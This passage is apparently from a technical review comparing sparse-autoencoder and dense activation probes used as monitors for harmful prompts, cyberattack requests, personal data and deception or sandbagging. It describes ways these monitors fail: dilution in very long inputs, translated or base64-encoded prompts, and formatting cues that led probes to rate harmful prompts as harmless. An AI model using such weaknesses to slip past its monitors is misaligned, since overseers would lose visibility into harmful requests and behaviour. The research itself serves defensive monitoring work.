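CVDD is an older method that scores a text by its distance from the nearest of several cluster centres. Moving it to SAE latents raised its AUC by 0.114. Part of this gain may come from removing a component that worked badly rather than from the sparse basis, because the SAE encoder also replaced an embedding that CVDD normally trains. Two other detectors scored about 0.9 on raw activations, close to the best SAE-based ones.

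The gain for CVDD is compatible with the negative results for SAE probes because a distance-based detector can't learn which directions matter. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 among safe texts, and harmful texts differ only by a shift of 3 in the second coordinate. If the coordinates are normal and independent, the AUCs are:

- 0.98 for a dense probe with weights (0, 1), which it can learn from labels
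- 0.56 for the ordinary distance from the average safe text, because the first coordinate dominates it
- 0.95 for the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring the distance

A change of coordinates can greatly affect an ordinary distance. It affects a supervised probe much less, because the probe learns its own weights, and the Mahalanobis distance much less, because that distance corrects for the coordinates' scales. In this example, an SAE that gave the second coordinate its own latent and left out the first would greatly improve the ordinary distance but would not help the dense probe.

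Chen and colleagues claim that similar texts share a small set of active latents, which makes anomaly detection feasible despite the large number of dimensions. They don't claim that SAE latents are a good representation in general. The evidence for using a different set of latents in each cluster is mixed. FreqMask-KM uses one set for all clusters, and choosing the most frequent latents separately for each cluster lowered its mean AUC from 0.904 to 0.790. LearnedMask-LoRA, which learns a separate set for each cluster, did slightly better than either version.

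Chen and colleagues also say the 113-dataset study found exceptions in favour of SAE probes when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong. The study found that SAE probes did better on some individual datasets in those conditions, but not on average in any of the three.

Their detectors had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of harmless text. When the test data included two new harmless domains, the AUC of FreqMask-KM ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate harmless texts as more suspicious than harmful ones. Chen and colleagues raised the AUC to between 0.962 and 0.986 by rescaling the scores within each cluster. The rescaling used labels for 1% of the harmful texts and 1% of the new harmless ones, along with half of the familiar harmless texts.

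After the same correction, LearnedMask-LoRA scored between 0.976 and 0.990 and beat the supervised dense probe on all six models, by 0.006 to 0.023. This is a better result for SAEs than any average in the 113-dataset study, but labels were not scarce here, since one percent of the harmful texts is about 3,100 examples, three times the largest training set in that study. The Gaussian mixture on raw activations also improved with the correction, and on one model, GPT-oss 20B, it beat both SAE-based detectors. With only about ten labelled examples each of harmful and new harmless text, FreqMask-KM scored between 0.730 and 0.892.

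## Probes that read a whole text instead of one token

The probes in the 113-dataset study read only the last token of each text. This works if the language model has carried the relevant information forward to that token, but it may not carry forward a detail mentioned once, hundreds of tokens earlier. Three studies found an advantage for SAE probes, and all three pooled latents over the whole text. Part of that advantage may have come from the pooling, which dense probes can also use.

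### How pooling treats latents and raw coordinates

Mean pooling averages each latent or coordinate over the tokens of a text, and max pooling keeps its highest value. Both turn texts of any length into vectors of the same size, which logistic regression can take as input.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a concept is present at a token when both are high. Text A contains the concept at its second token. Text B contains two unrelated concepts, one that raises the first coordinate and one that raises the second. An SAE latent for the concept has an encoder that adds the two coordinates and a JumpReLU threshold of 3.

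| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Token 2 | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Token 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Last token | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean of each coordinate | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Maximum of each coordinate | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Maximum of the latent | 4 | 0 |

The two texts have the same last token, mean and maximum of the raw coordinates, so no classifier given only these can tell the texts apart. The maximum for text B combines the first coordinate of one token with the second coordinate of another, giving a vector that matches no token in the text. The latent avoids mixing tokens in this way because the encoder combines the coordinates within each token before the maximum is taken across tokens.

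A dense probe can do the same if it scores each token first and then takes the highest score. With weights (1, 1), the highest scores are 4 for text A and 2 for text B. (The order makes no difference for the mean, since the average of w·a over the tokens equals w times the average activation.) The SAE has a practical advantage because its directions are already fixed, so a researcher can compute the maxima once and fit an ordinary logistic regression to them. A dense probe has to learn its direction while the highest-scoring token changes with the weights, which makes the training problem non-convex.

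In longer texts, mean pooling dilutes a brief signal more, while max pooling is more likely to pick up a false firing. A latent that fires once with a value of 4 has a maximum of 4 in a text of any length, but its mean is 0.4 over 10 tokens and 0.004 over 1,000. If each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false firing, the chance of at least one is about 1% in a text of 10 tokens and 63% in a text of 1,000.

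The evidence on whether to use mean or max pooling for latents is mixed. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that mean pooling was slightly better on 35 classification tasks, with texts cut to 128 tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues list scores for 46 datasets, using an SAE with an L0 of 408, and max pooling beat mean pooling on 39 of them and lost on one.

### Gains from max-pooled latents

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described early experiments at Anthropic on telling harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They probed the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. The classifiers were logistic regressions trained on synthetic prompts, with an L1 penalty for latents and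 an L2 penalty for raw activations.

On the synthetic test sets, SAE probes with max pooling matched or slightly beat the dense probes for the small model and beat them for Sonnet. SAE probes on last-token latents had no such lead. On a test set written by people, however, last-token probes did better than max-pooled ones for the small model, and probes on raw activations slightly beat probes on latents for Sonnet.

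Bricken and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that max pooling had overfitted to the synthetic prompts. Max pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and so more chances to fit accidental patterns. The synthetic data contained misleading patterns, including one based on formatting instructions. A deployed monitor would read prompts from people, so the result on human-written prompts matters more than the lead on synthetic ones.

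Unlike the training data of most downloaded SAEs, the data for these SAEs contained extra biology text, which improved the SAE probe on every test set except the human-written one. It also mattered that the SAE's training data and the classifier's data used the same conversation markers as the language model's training data.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested the idea at OpenAI without task-specific SAE training. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents and took activations from a version of GPT-4o as input. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of the model's general training data, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Its TopK rule kept 64 latents per token. For probing, they replaced this rule with a single threshold for all latents, set so that 64 were still active on average. They max-pooled the latents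 across tokens and trained the probe on the 1,000 whose means differed most between classes.

The experiments covered four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, recognising GPT-4o's wrong answers to factual questions, and judging whether a film review was positive. With enough labels, pooled SAE probes beat last-token dense probes on every task except the film reviews. Dense probes did worse with max-pooled raw activations than with the last token's activations, as the three-token example would suggest. They also did much worse with the average of the activations, each scaled to length 1, than with the last token's.

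Pooling hurt performance on the film reviews, where the last token already holds most of the signal. With few labels, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token dense probe, and it improved when it used only the last token's latents. Tillman and Mossing attributed the weaker result to noise that max pooling added from other tokens.

Tillman and Mossing's strongest alternative to SAE probes was a method they call prompted probing. After the text, they add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and train a dense probe on the last token of the extended prompt. The model itself can then gather the relevant information from earlier tokens. Prompted probing was generally the best method when labels were few, and it performed about as well as pooled SAE probes when there were many. It requires running the model again for monitoring, so they recommend SAE probes when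 computing power for monitoring is limited. Combining the two methods did not substantially improve performance on the harassment task.

### How much of the gain comes from sparsity

Tillman and Mossing also max-pooled the encoder's outputs before the threshold had set most of them to zero. These values are not sparse, yet the probes did about as well. Mathematics explains part of this. A threshold never turns a larger input into a smaller output, so

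max over t of σ(xₜ) = σ(max over t of xₜ)

where xₜ is the encoder's output for one latent at token t. Applying the threshold first therefore only removes low maxima. The probe without a threshold has the score

w₁ × (max over t of E₁·aₜ) + w₂ × (max over t of E₂·aₜ) + … + a constant

where each Eᵢ is an encoder direction. Such a probe uses the SAE as a supply of ready-made directions for scoring tokens, not as a source of sparse codes. Tillman and Mossing also saw no difference between L1 and L2 penalties, although the statistical argument for SAE probes depends on L1. Their results support choosing directions with an SAE, but give little support to the sparse prior.

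Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, moved even further from probing a few latents by keeping every latent, up to 131,072, from Gemma Scope SAEs on three Gemma 2 models. For each text, they summed each latent's values over all tokens and replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. These binary values show roughly which latents fired in the text, but not how often or how strongly. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to these values.

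The tasks were detecting jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. In toxicity tests with training sets of different sizes, the method had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a dense probe and 0.75 to 0.80 for a few latents chosen by their class means.

The size of the lead depends on whether scores are summarized by their peak or their average. Across layers, models and pairs of training and test languages, the full set of latents had the highest peak scores but varied widely, while a few selected latents had a higher average. Gallifant and colleagues call the full set superior because of its peaks, but someone who had to choose one configuration in advance would care more about the average. The study's dense probe also read only the last token, so the comparison changes both the type of input and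 the amount of text.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant benefit from replacing latents with zeros and ones in their own setting. This makes pooling a likelier source of the lead than the conversion, though the tasks and the number of latents also differed.

### Adding a classifier for the reconstruction error

Bricken and colleagues also tried to recover the information the SAE had lost. They trained a dense, L2-penalized logistic regression on the reconstruction error alone, then fitted the usual L1 classifier to the latents plus that regression's predicted probability. In a last-token test on Sonnet where the latents did worse than raw activations, adding this probability closed the gap.

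This design keeps the L1 penalty from suppressing the dense direction, because the L2 classifier learns that direction and the L1 classifier needs only one weight to use it.

Classifiers using only the reconstruction error did about as well as those using the latents or the raw activations, which is surprising if the SAE had captured the relevant concepts. Bricken and colleagues suggested that shrinkage causes this by leaving part of each concept in the error. A classifier can use a weak copy of a signal almost as well as a strong one if the noise is small. The error may instead contain separate information about harmfulness that an incomplete dictionary missed. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate which explanation was correct.

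They also compared decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time. Trees trained on latents beat trees trained on raw activations, though both did worse than logistic regression. Trees benefit more from meaningful axes than dense probes do, because a single split cannot combine coordinates into a new direction.

### A dense probe that learns where to look

Kantamneni and colleagues argued that Anthropic's comparison needed a stronger dense baseline than the maximum of each raw coordinate. They built a dense alternative, called an attention probe, with two learned vectors q and v:

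score = α₁(v·a₁) + α₂(v·a₂) + … + αₙ(v·aₙ)

αₜ = exp(q·aₜ) / (exp(q·a₁) + … + exp(q·aₙ))

The product v·aₜ is an ordinary dense probe's score for token t. The weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of these scores. The vector q determines which tokens count most. If q is zero, all tokens count equally and the probe is equivalent to a dense probe on the mean activation. If q is large, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest q·aₜ.

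In the three-token example, setting q = v = (1, 1) gives the middle token of text A a weight of 0.96 and the text a score of 3.86. Text B scores 1.87, so a cut-off of 3 separates the two. The attention probe has 2d learned weights, or 7,168 for Gemma 2 9B. It is not strictly a linear classifier, because the attention weights αₜ depend on the activations, but it uses no SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on what they describe as 60 randomly chosen datasets, using SAE probes with k = 128. They reported how often an SAE probe won:

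| SAE probe | Dense probe | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| max pooling | last token | 19.6% |
| last token or max pooling | last token or attention | 8.7% |

In the last comparison, validation scores decided which method to use on each side. The three rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, the number of datasets for which the paper lists scores. (Comparing the listed scores directly gives the max-pooled probe 11 wins over the last-token dense probe instead of nine.)

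These are some of the AUCs, for the SAE with an L0 of 408:

| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max pooling | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a post hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Does a tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is a New York address in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is a medical text about digestive diseases? | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
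| Was a historical figure a politician? | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.760 |
| Do two sentences mean the same thing? | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.867 |

Both kinds of pooling help on the first four tasks, where a few informative words can appear anywhere in the text. Whether two sentences mean the same thing depends on how they relate, so a list of the latents that fired somewhere in the text is a poor summary. The language model has to compare the sentences itself, and the last token is a natural place to look for the result of that comparison.

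Max pooling therefore made the SAE probe win more often but improved its average performance only slightly. Over the 46 datasets, its mean AUC was still about 0.010 below that of the last-token dense probe, compared with about 0.015 below without max pooling, because large gains on some tasks came with large losses on others. The attention probe's mean AUC was about 0.006 above that of the last-token dense probe, and so about 0.016 above that of the max-pooled SAE probe.

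### What remains of the advantage

The pooled SAE probe still had the highest score on some tasks. On the medical texts, it scored 0.031 higher than the attention probe. But a simpler dense method, which concatenates the 20 leading principal components of every token, scored 0.677 there, only 0.009 below the SAE probe. With scores this close on a single dataset, the difference could be due to chance.

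None of the three favourable studies included an attention probe or a dense probe that scored every token before taking the maximum:

| Study | Pooling for latents | Dense probes for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | last token, max | last token, max of each coordinate |
| Gallifant and colleagues | sum, then zeros and ones | last token |
| Tillman and Mossing | last token, max | last token, max, mean, prompted |

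Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention-based pooling might improve probes on both latents and raw activations. Tillman and Mossing's prompted probe is a strong alternative and beat the SAE when there were few labels, but it uses more computation than a probe that only reads the original activations.

The attention probe shows that pooling can account for much of the advantage, but not that it explains every favourable result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the results to pooling alone, because the studies also differ in their tasks, latents and classifiers. It recommends experiments that vary the pooling and the selection of latents while keeping the model, layer, data split, number of labels and amount of tuning fixed. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's task may also be one of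 the few that favour SAE probes, but they could not check this because they did not have access to the dataset.

The most important gap is that the 46 scores come from probes trained with plentiful labels, which let an attention probe learn both which tokens to weight and what to detect in them. With few labels, taking the maximum of existing latents over the text might work better, since both the directions and the pooling rule are fixed. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that attention probes had lower AUCs when trained on a few spam emails and many ordinary ones, though they often had high recall when trained on balanced data. The attention probe's lead may therefore not carry over to small training sets, although this result doesn't establish that pooled latents would do better there.

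The attention probe needs less computation than a probe on sparse autoencoder latents. On Gemma 2 9B it takes about 7,200 multiplications per token, while computing 128 latents takes about 459,000. Choosing those latents also requires running the full encoder over the training texts.

### Pooling over very long texts

An attention probe can fail when texts are much longer than those in its training data. Suppose q·aₜ is 5 for each of 20 harmful tokens and 0 for all others. In a text with 1,000 other tokens, the harmful ones receive about 75% of the total weight, since 20 × e⁵ is about 2,970. With 900,000 other tokens, they receive about 0.3% and barely affect the probe's score.

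Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem at Google DeepMind while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mainly on short prompts because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They tested on prompts that included harmful requests among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

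One of their solutions, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

score = (max over t of v₁·yₜ) + (max over t of v₂·yₜ) + …

Here yₜ is the activation after a small neural network transforms it, and the probe learns each vector v from labels. A probe on max-pooled encoder outputs has the same form, except that it has no such network and takes its directions from an SAE instead of learning them for the task.

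MultiMax caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged many harmless texts, probably because a single misleading token can decide the result. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further tests, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. One stray token has less influence, and the rest of a long text can't dilute a harmful passage.

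| Probe | Trained on long texts | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | no | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | no | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | no | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Max of Rolling Means Attention | no | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention | yes | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary harmless prompts. A version of the selected probe that used MultiMax pooling at test time had a slightly lower error of 2.50%, but its results were less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same texts, had an error of 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much as a probe.

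The choice of pooling affected test error much more than the random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points. Choosing the start that did best on validation data, instead of a typical one, lowered test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Typical runs of the best design and the mean-pooled linear design differed by 3.9 points.

Kramár and colleagues did not test an SAE probe, so their results don't show how pooled latents would do on such long texts. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues suggest that an ordinary attention probe may be the best choice for tasks where deployment does not differ much from training, because it performed very well on public datasets with similar training and test texts.

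## Results when test texts differ from training texts

Researchers call texts out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ in kind from the texts a probe was trained on. They may be in a different language, come from a different source or, as in the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, combine familiar concepts in new ways. Several studies have compared SAE probes with dense probes on OOD texts, and their results disagree.

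### Spurious patterns and narrow latents

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and fails on new texts of the same kind. A spurious correlation holds for all texts of that kind but fails elsewhere, while the true signal holds for all texts. More labels help a probe ignore noise, but they can't help it distinguish a spurious correlation from the true signal. Both fit every example from the same source, so which one the probe learns depends on its inductive bias.

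The inductive bias of SAE probes may favour the true signal. A dense probe can combine many faint cues, including spurious ones, whereas a probe limited to a few latents has to rely on the strongest cues, which ought to include the concept itself.

A small example illustrates the assumption behind this hope. Suppose every positive training text activates two latents, one for the concept and one for an artifact of how the researchers collected the texts, and no negative text activates either. In the test texts, the artifact latent activates on half of the positives and half of the negatives.

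| Latents the probe uses | AUC on training texts | AUC on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| concept only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| both, with equal weights | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| accident only | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An L2 penalty splits the weight between the two latents and gives the middle result. An L1 penalty can put all the weight on one latent, but the training data don't determine which one. If each latent gets the weight half the time, the average AUC is 0.75, lower than the L2 probe's. If the accident latent has larger values, the L1 penalty will favour it because it needs a smaller weight. A sparse probe therefore generalises better only if the SAE represents the concept more cleanly than it represents the accidents. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that it does, since a dictionary may contain latents for spurious patterns that are just as good as its latents for the signal.

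A latent may fire on a narrower range of texts than the label covers. Suppose the weighted sum inside a latent's encoder averages 10 when an English text contains some phrase, 4 when a French text contains its translation, and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A threshold of 7 makes the latent an almost perfect detector in English, but in French it almost never fires, so its AUC there is about 0.5. A dense probe with the same direction has no threshold, and its AUC in French is 0.998 because 4 is four standard deviations above 0.

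### Translated and encoded prompts

The best-known result in favour of SAE probes comes from early experiments at Anthropic on harmful prompts about biological weapons. Bricken and colleagues converted one of their synthetic test sets into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. On the converted prompts, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the dense probe had 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

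In one example, a student asks a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia. The dense probe classified the question differently depending on whether the student wrote in full sentences or in texting shorthand. The SAE probe correctly classified it as harmless both times.

This SAE was unusually well suited to the task because 90% of its training data was biology text. The probe also took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. Neither condition holds for most of the SAE probes that did worse than dense probes.

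Translating a prompt preserves its content, including any accidental patterns from how the researchers generated it. Prompts written by people are a harder test of whether a probe has learned the true signal, and dense probes did slightly better on them for Claude 3 Sonnet. Both the SAE and dense probes relied on a misleading pattern in the synthetic data. When Bricken and colleagues gave harmful prompts the kind of formatting instructions that the training data associated with harmless ones, both probes rated almost all the harmful prompts as harmless.

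Gallifant and colleagues provide further evidence that latents can carry over between languages. They trained toxicity classifiers on SAE latents from English text and tested them on Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. The classifiers did only moderately worse than ones trained in the target language. They used every latent in the SAE, so they didn't depend on any single latent firing in every language. Both sets of classifiers used SAE latents, so the comparison doesn't show whether a dense probe's performance would have dropped more or less.

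### Eight shifted datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on eight of their datasets as usual, then tested each probe on 300 examples of a different kind:

- For three tasks that detect a phrase ("living room", "social security" and "control group"), they changed the language of the texts.
- For three tasks about historical figures (whether the person was male, American or a politician), they altered the way the names were written or used cartoon characters instead.
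- For two tasks, on grammaticality and logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed as extreme versions of the originals.

Dense logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe overall. The eight datasets provide broader evidence than a single test set of prompts about one subject, but three of them make nearly the same change to nearly the same task. The researchers also didn't repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested only one SAE, whose low L0 may have put the SAE probes at a disadvantage.

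### The "living room" latent

One of the eight cases shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task is to decide whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". SAE latent 122,774, which is automatically described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, has an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 on French translations.

To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each version. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it didn't activate at all on the French one. Although its description fits the label, the latent appears to detect an English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

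An AUC of 0.64 is still above chance, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the test set is balanced. By the earlier formula, (1 + R)/2, a latent with no false firings would need to fire on 28% of the French positives to reach this score. Some of the translated sentences may still activate the latent, even though the isolated phrase does not.

### Removing irrelevant latents

An SAE probe could fail on new texts because some of its latents are spurious, or because its relevant latents are brittle and stop working. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to separate these explanations on three tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly: living rooms, politicians and logical entailment. For each task, they took the eight latents whose means differed most between classes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one. They then told OpenAI's o1 model how the test texts would differ and asked it to rank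 the latents by relevance, with those that looked spurious near the bottom. They trained probes on the top one to eight latents in this ranking.

These are the eight latents for the living-room task, with the AUC of each one alone:

| Rank by o1 | What the latent responds to, according to its description | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | indoor locations and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
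| 3 | rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | parts of a house, such as the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | places and attractions, often in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The seventh latent looks spurious. It separates the English sentences well, although its description has nothing to do with living rooms, and in French it does slightly worse than guessing. o1 ranked it low without access to the French scores. The four latents that o1 ranked highest average a French AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the other four. The ranking is far from reliable, however, since the latent ranked last has the best French score. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this latent's description may be wrong, or that the test set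 itself has a spurious quality.

Keeping only the top latent raised the OOD AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. Removing spurious latents seems to help a little, though with 300 test examples a gain of 0.024 could be due to chance. According to the paper's text, pruning increased the AUC by 0.077 on the politician task, but the paper's conclusion that this task needs all eight latents makes sense only if the AUC fell by that amount.

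For living rooms, the probe with one latent has the same AUC as that latent, 0.64, so the probe with all eight must have scored about 0.62. AUC therefore fell by about 0.38 from English to French, and pruning recovered only about 6% of that loss. Most of the loss occurred because the relevant latent works poorly in French. Choosing latents by their descriptions can't fix this, because a person reading "mentions of living rooms" would also have kept this latent.

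### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues hoped that sparse probes would generalise better, and designed their experiment to test this. They trained probes on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wants something harmful. The prompts included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful at first. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of disguise that the training set didn't contain.

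The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training set and were almost perfect on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Selecting latents by class means and selecting them with an L1 penalty gave similar results.

The researchers suspected that the SAEs caused the gap to the dense probe, because Gemma Scope's training data contained no real conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so a lack of such prompts in the SAEs' training data probably didn't cause the remaining gap.

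The fine-tuned SAEs still lost information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts. Training a dense probe on their reconstructions instead of the activations lowered its OOD AUC by 0.039, not much less than the drop of 0.048 with the original SAEs. AUC on familiar prompts again barely fell, perhaps because these prompts contain so many cues that a probe can do without some of them.

This result is limited evidence for two reasons. The dense probe's AUC of 0.999 left almost no room for SAE probes to do better. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE latents to find and remove spurious formatting differences between their harmful and harmless training prompts. Without this cleaning, the dense probe might have learned those differences and generalised less well. They acknowledge that this slightly favours the dense probe, though they think they could have found the differences by other means.

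### Whether a question can be answered

A label such as "this text mentions a living room" has a narrow meaning, so one might expect a more abstract concept to test generalisation better. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose answerability, which is whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, and tested the probes on four other datasets:

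- IDK: questions about short passages, in the style of SQuAD
- BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations: calculations in which one of the variables may have no given value
- celebrities: questions about the age of a person who is either a famous actor or has an invented name

Each SAE probe used a single latent from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents. At layer 31, the best SAE probe had an accuracy of about 0.8 on new SQuAD examples, compared with about 0.9 for the dense probe. On the other datasets, neither kind of probe was consistently better. Both did well on equations. A few latents matched the dense probe on IDK and did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly, but these latents did poorly on BoolQ. The dense probe's out-of-distribution accuracy varied greatly between training sets drawn at random from the same data.

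The latents that did well on celebrities are weaker evidence for SAE probes than they seem. Heindrich and colleagues tested several top latents, and someone without labels from the new dataset wouldn't know which to use. In most of the experiments, they read the latents before applying the threshold, so the successes show that the SAE contains a useful direction but don't show that sparse codes generalise. Reading the latents after the threshold left fewer useful ones but gave similar results overall.

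When Heindrich and colleagues searched for latents using labels from each dataset separately, they found a latent with an accuracy above 80% for each dataset, but these were not the latents that the search on SQuAD had found. A dictionary can therefore contain a good latent for each kind of answerability but not one for answerability in general.

Groups of up to five latents were more accurate than the best single latent on SQuAD, but no better on the other datasets. Larger groups also had directions more similar to the dense probe's. Heindrich and colleagues take this as weak evidence that dense probes learn a specialised mixture of more general directions. If so, some latents could generalise better than a dense probe, but the training labels alone aren't enough to identify them.

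### Personal data in messages to an AI agent

The strongest recent claim for SAE probes comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, in which Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, describes its own work. Goodfire and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. To protect customers' privacy, they trained the probes only on messages generated by a language model, then tested them on real ones.

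The probes read activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and classified every token separately. Goodfire trained its own SAE for these probes, with 32,768 latents, on English and Japanese web text. On real messages, the SAE probe found a larger share of the personal data than any probe on raw activations, including an attention probe that Goodfire had tuned extensively. The lead was much smaller on generated messages, so the SAE probe's advantage was mainly in generalizing from generated messages to real ones. Rakuten has since deployed it.

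Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and chose a random forest for the latents and XGBoost for the activations because each did best on its input. Both methods are nonlinear and combine many decision trees. Decision trees also did better on latents than on raw activations in the Anthropic experiments. The SAE probe also beat the dense attention probe, which doesn't use trees, so trees are unlikely to explain its whole lead.

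DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, found as many of the items as the SAE probe when a detection had to match an item's exact boundaries, and more when covering half of the item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still useful because adding new ones takes little compute and doesn't affect those already in use.

Goodfire was surprised that its SAE probes performed best and offers several possible reasons. The change from generated to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. Classifying single tokens is a different task from classifying whole prompts. Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On generated English messages, the SAE probe had no advantage.

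Finally, it suggests that a smaller dictionary splits concepts less. Its SAE had eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, while most earlier work used about 32 times as many. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference, even down to about 4.6 times as many latents as dimensions, but they compared widths only on test texts similar to the training texts. When the test texts differed, they used only an SAE with about 37 times as many, so nobody has yet tested whether narrower dictionaries generalise better to such texts.

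### Restricting a probe without an SAE

If restricting a probe to meaningful directions helps it generalise, those directions need not come from an SAE. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used the leading principal components of the training activations instead. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to detect deception in role-play scenarios, averaging the activations over each response. They tested the probes on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

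They first tested whether restricting the probe to any subset of components could help. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 components most improved the score on the target dataset, and ended with 8 to 15 on average. The probe's weights came only from the role-play data, but the components were chosen using labels from the target dataset. A real user would not have those labels, so the resulting scores are an upper limit.

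Next, Yoo and Skapars chose components without using the target data. For each component, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated how well that contrast should generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs.

| Input to the probe | Insider trading report, AUC | Sandbagging, AUC |
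|---|---|---|
| full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| components chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the insider trading reports, the descriptions scored 0.881, compared with 0.706 for the full activation and an upper limit of 0.929, so they closed 78% of the gap. On sandbagging, they closed 25%. The third dataset was uninformative because the ordinary dense probe already scored 0.874 there.

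Using fewer inputs was not enough to produce the improvement. The 19 components with the largest variance did much worse than the selected ones on both datasets in the table, and the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation. The descriptions apparently supplied information about generalisation that the training labels didn't contain.

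Probes trained directly on the target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950 using the same 100 components, so the activations contained the necessary information. An ordinary dense probe trained on role-play did not find a direction that used this information well. A better inductive bias could therefore improve dense probes on unfamiliar texts, even when labels are plentiful.

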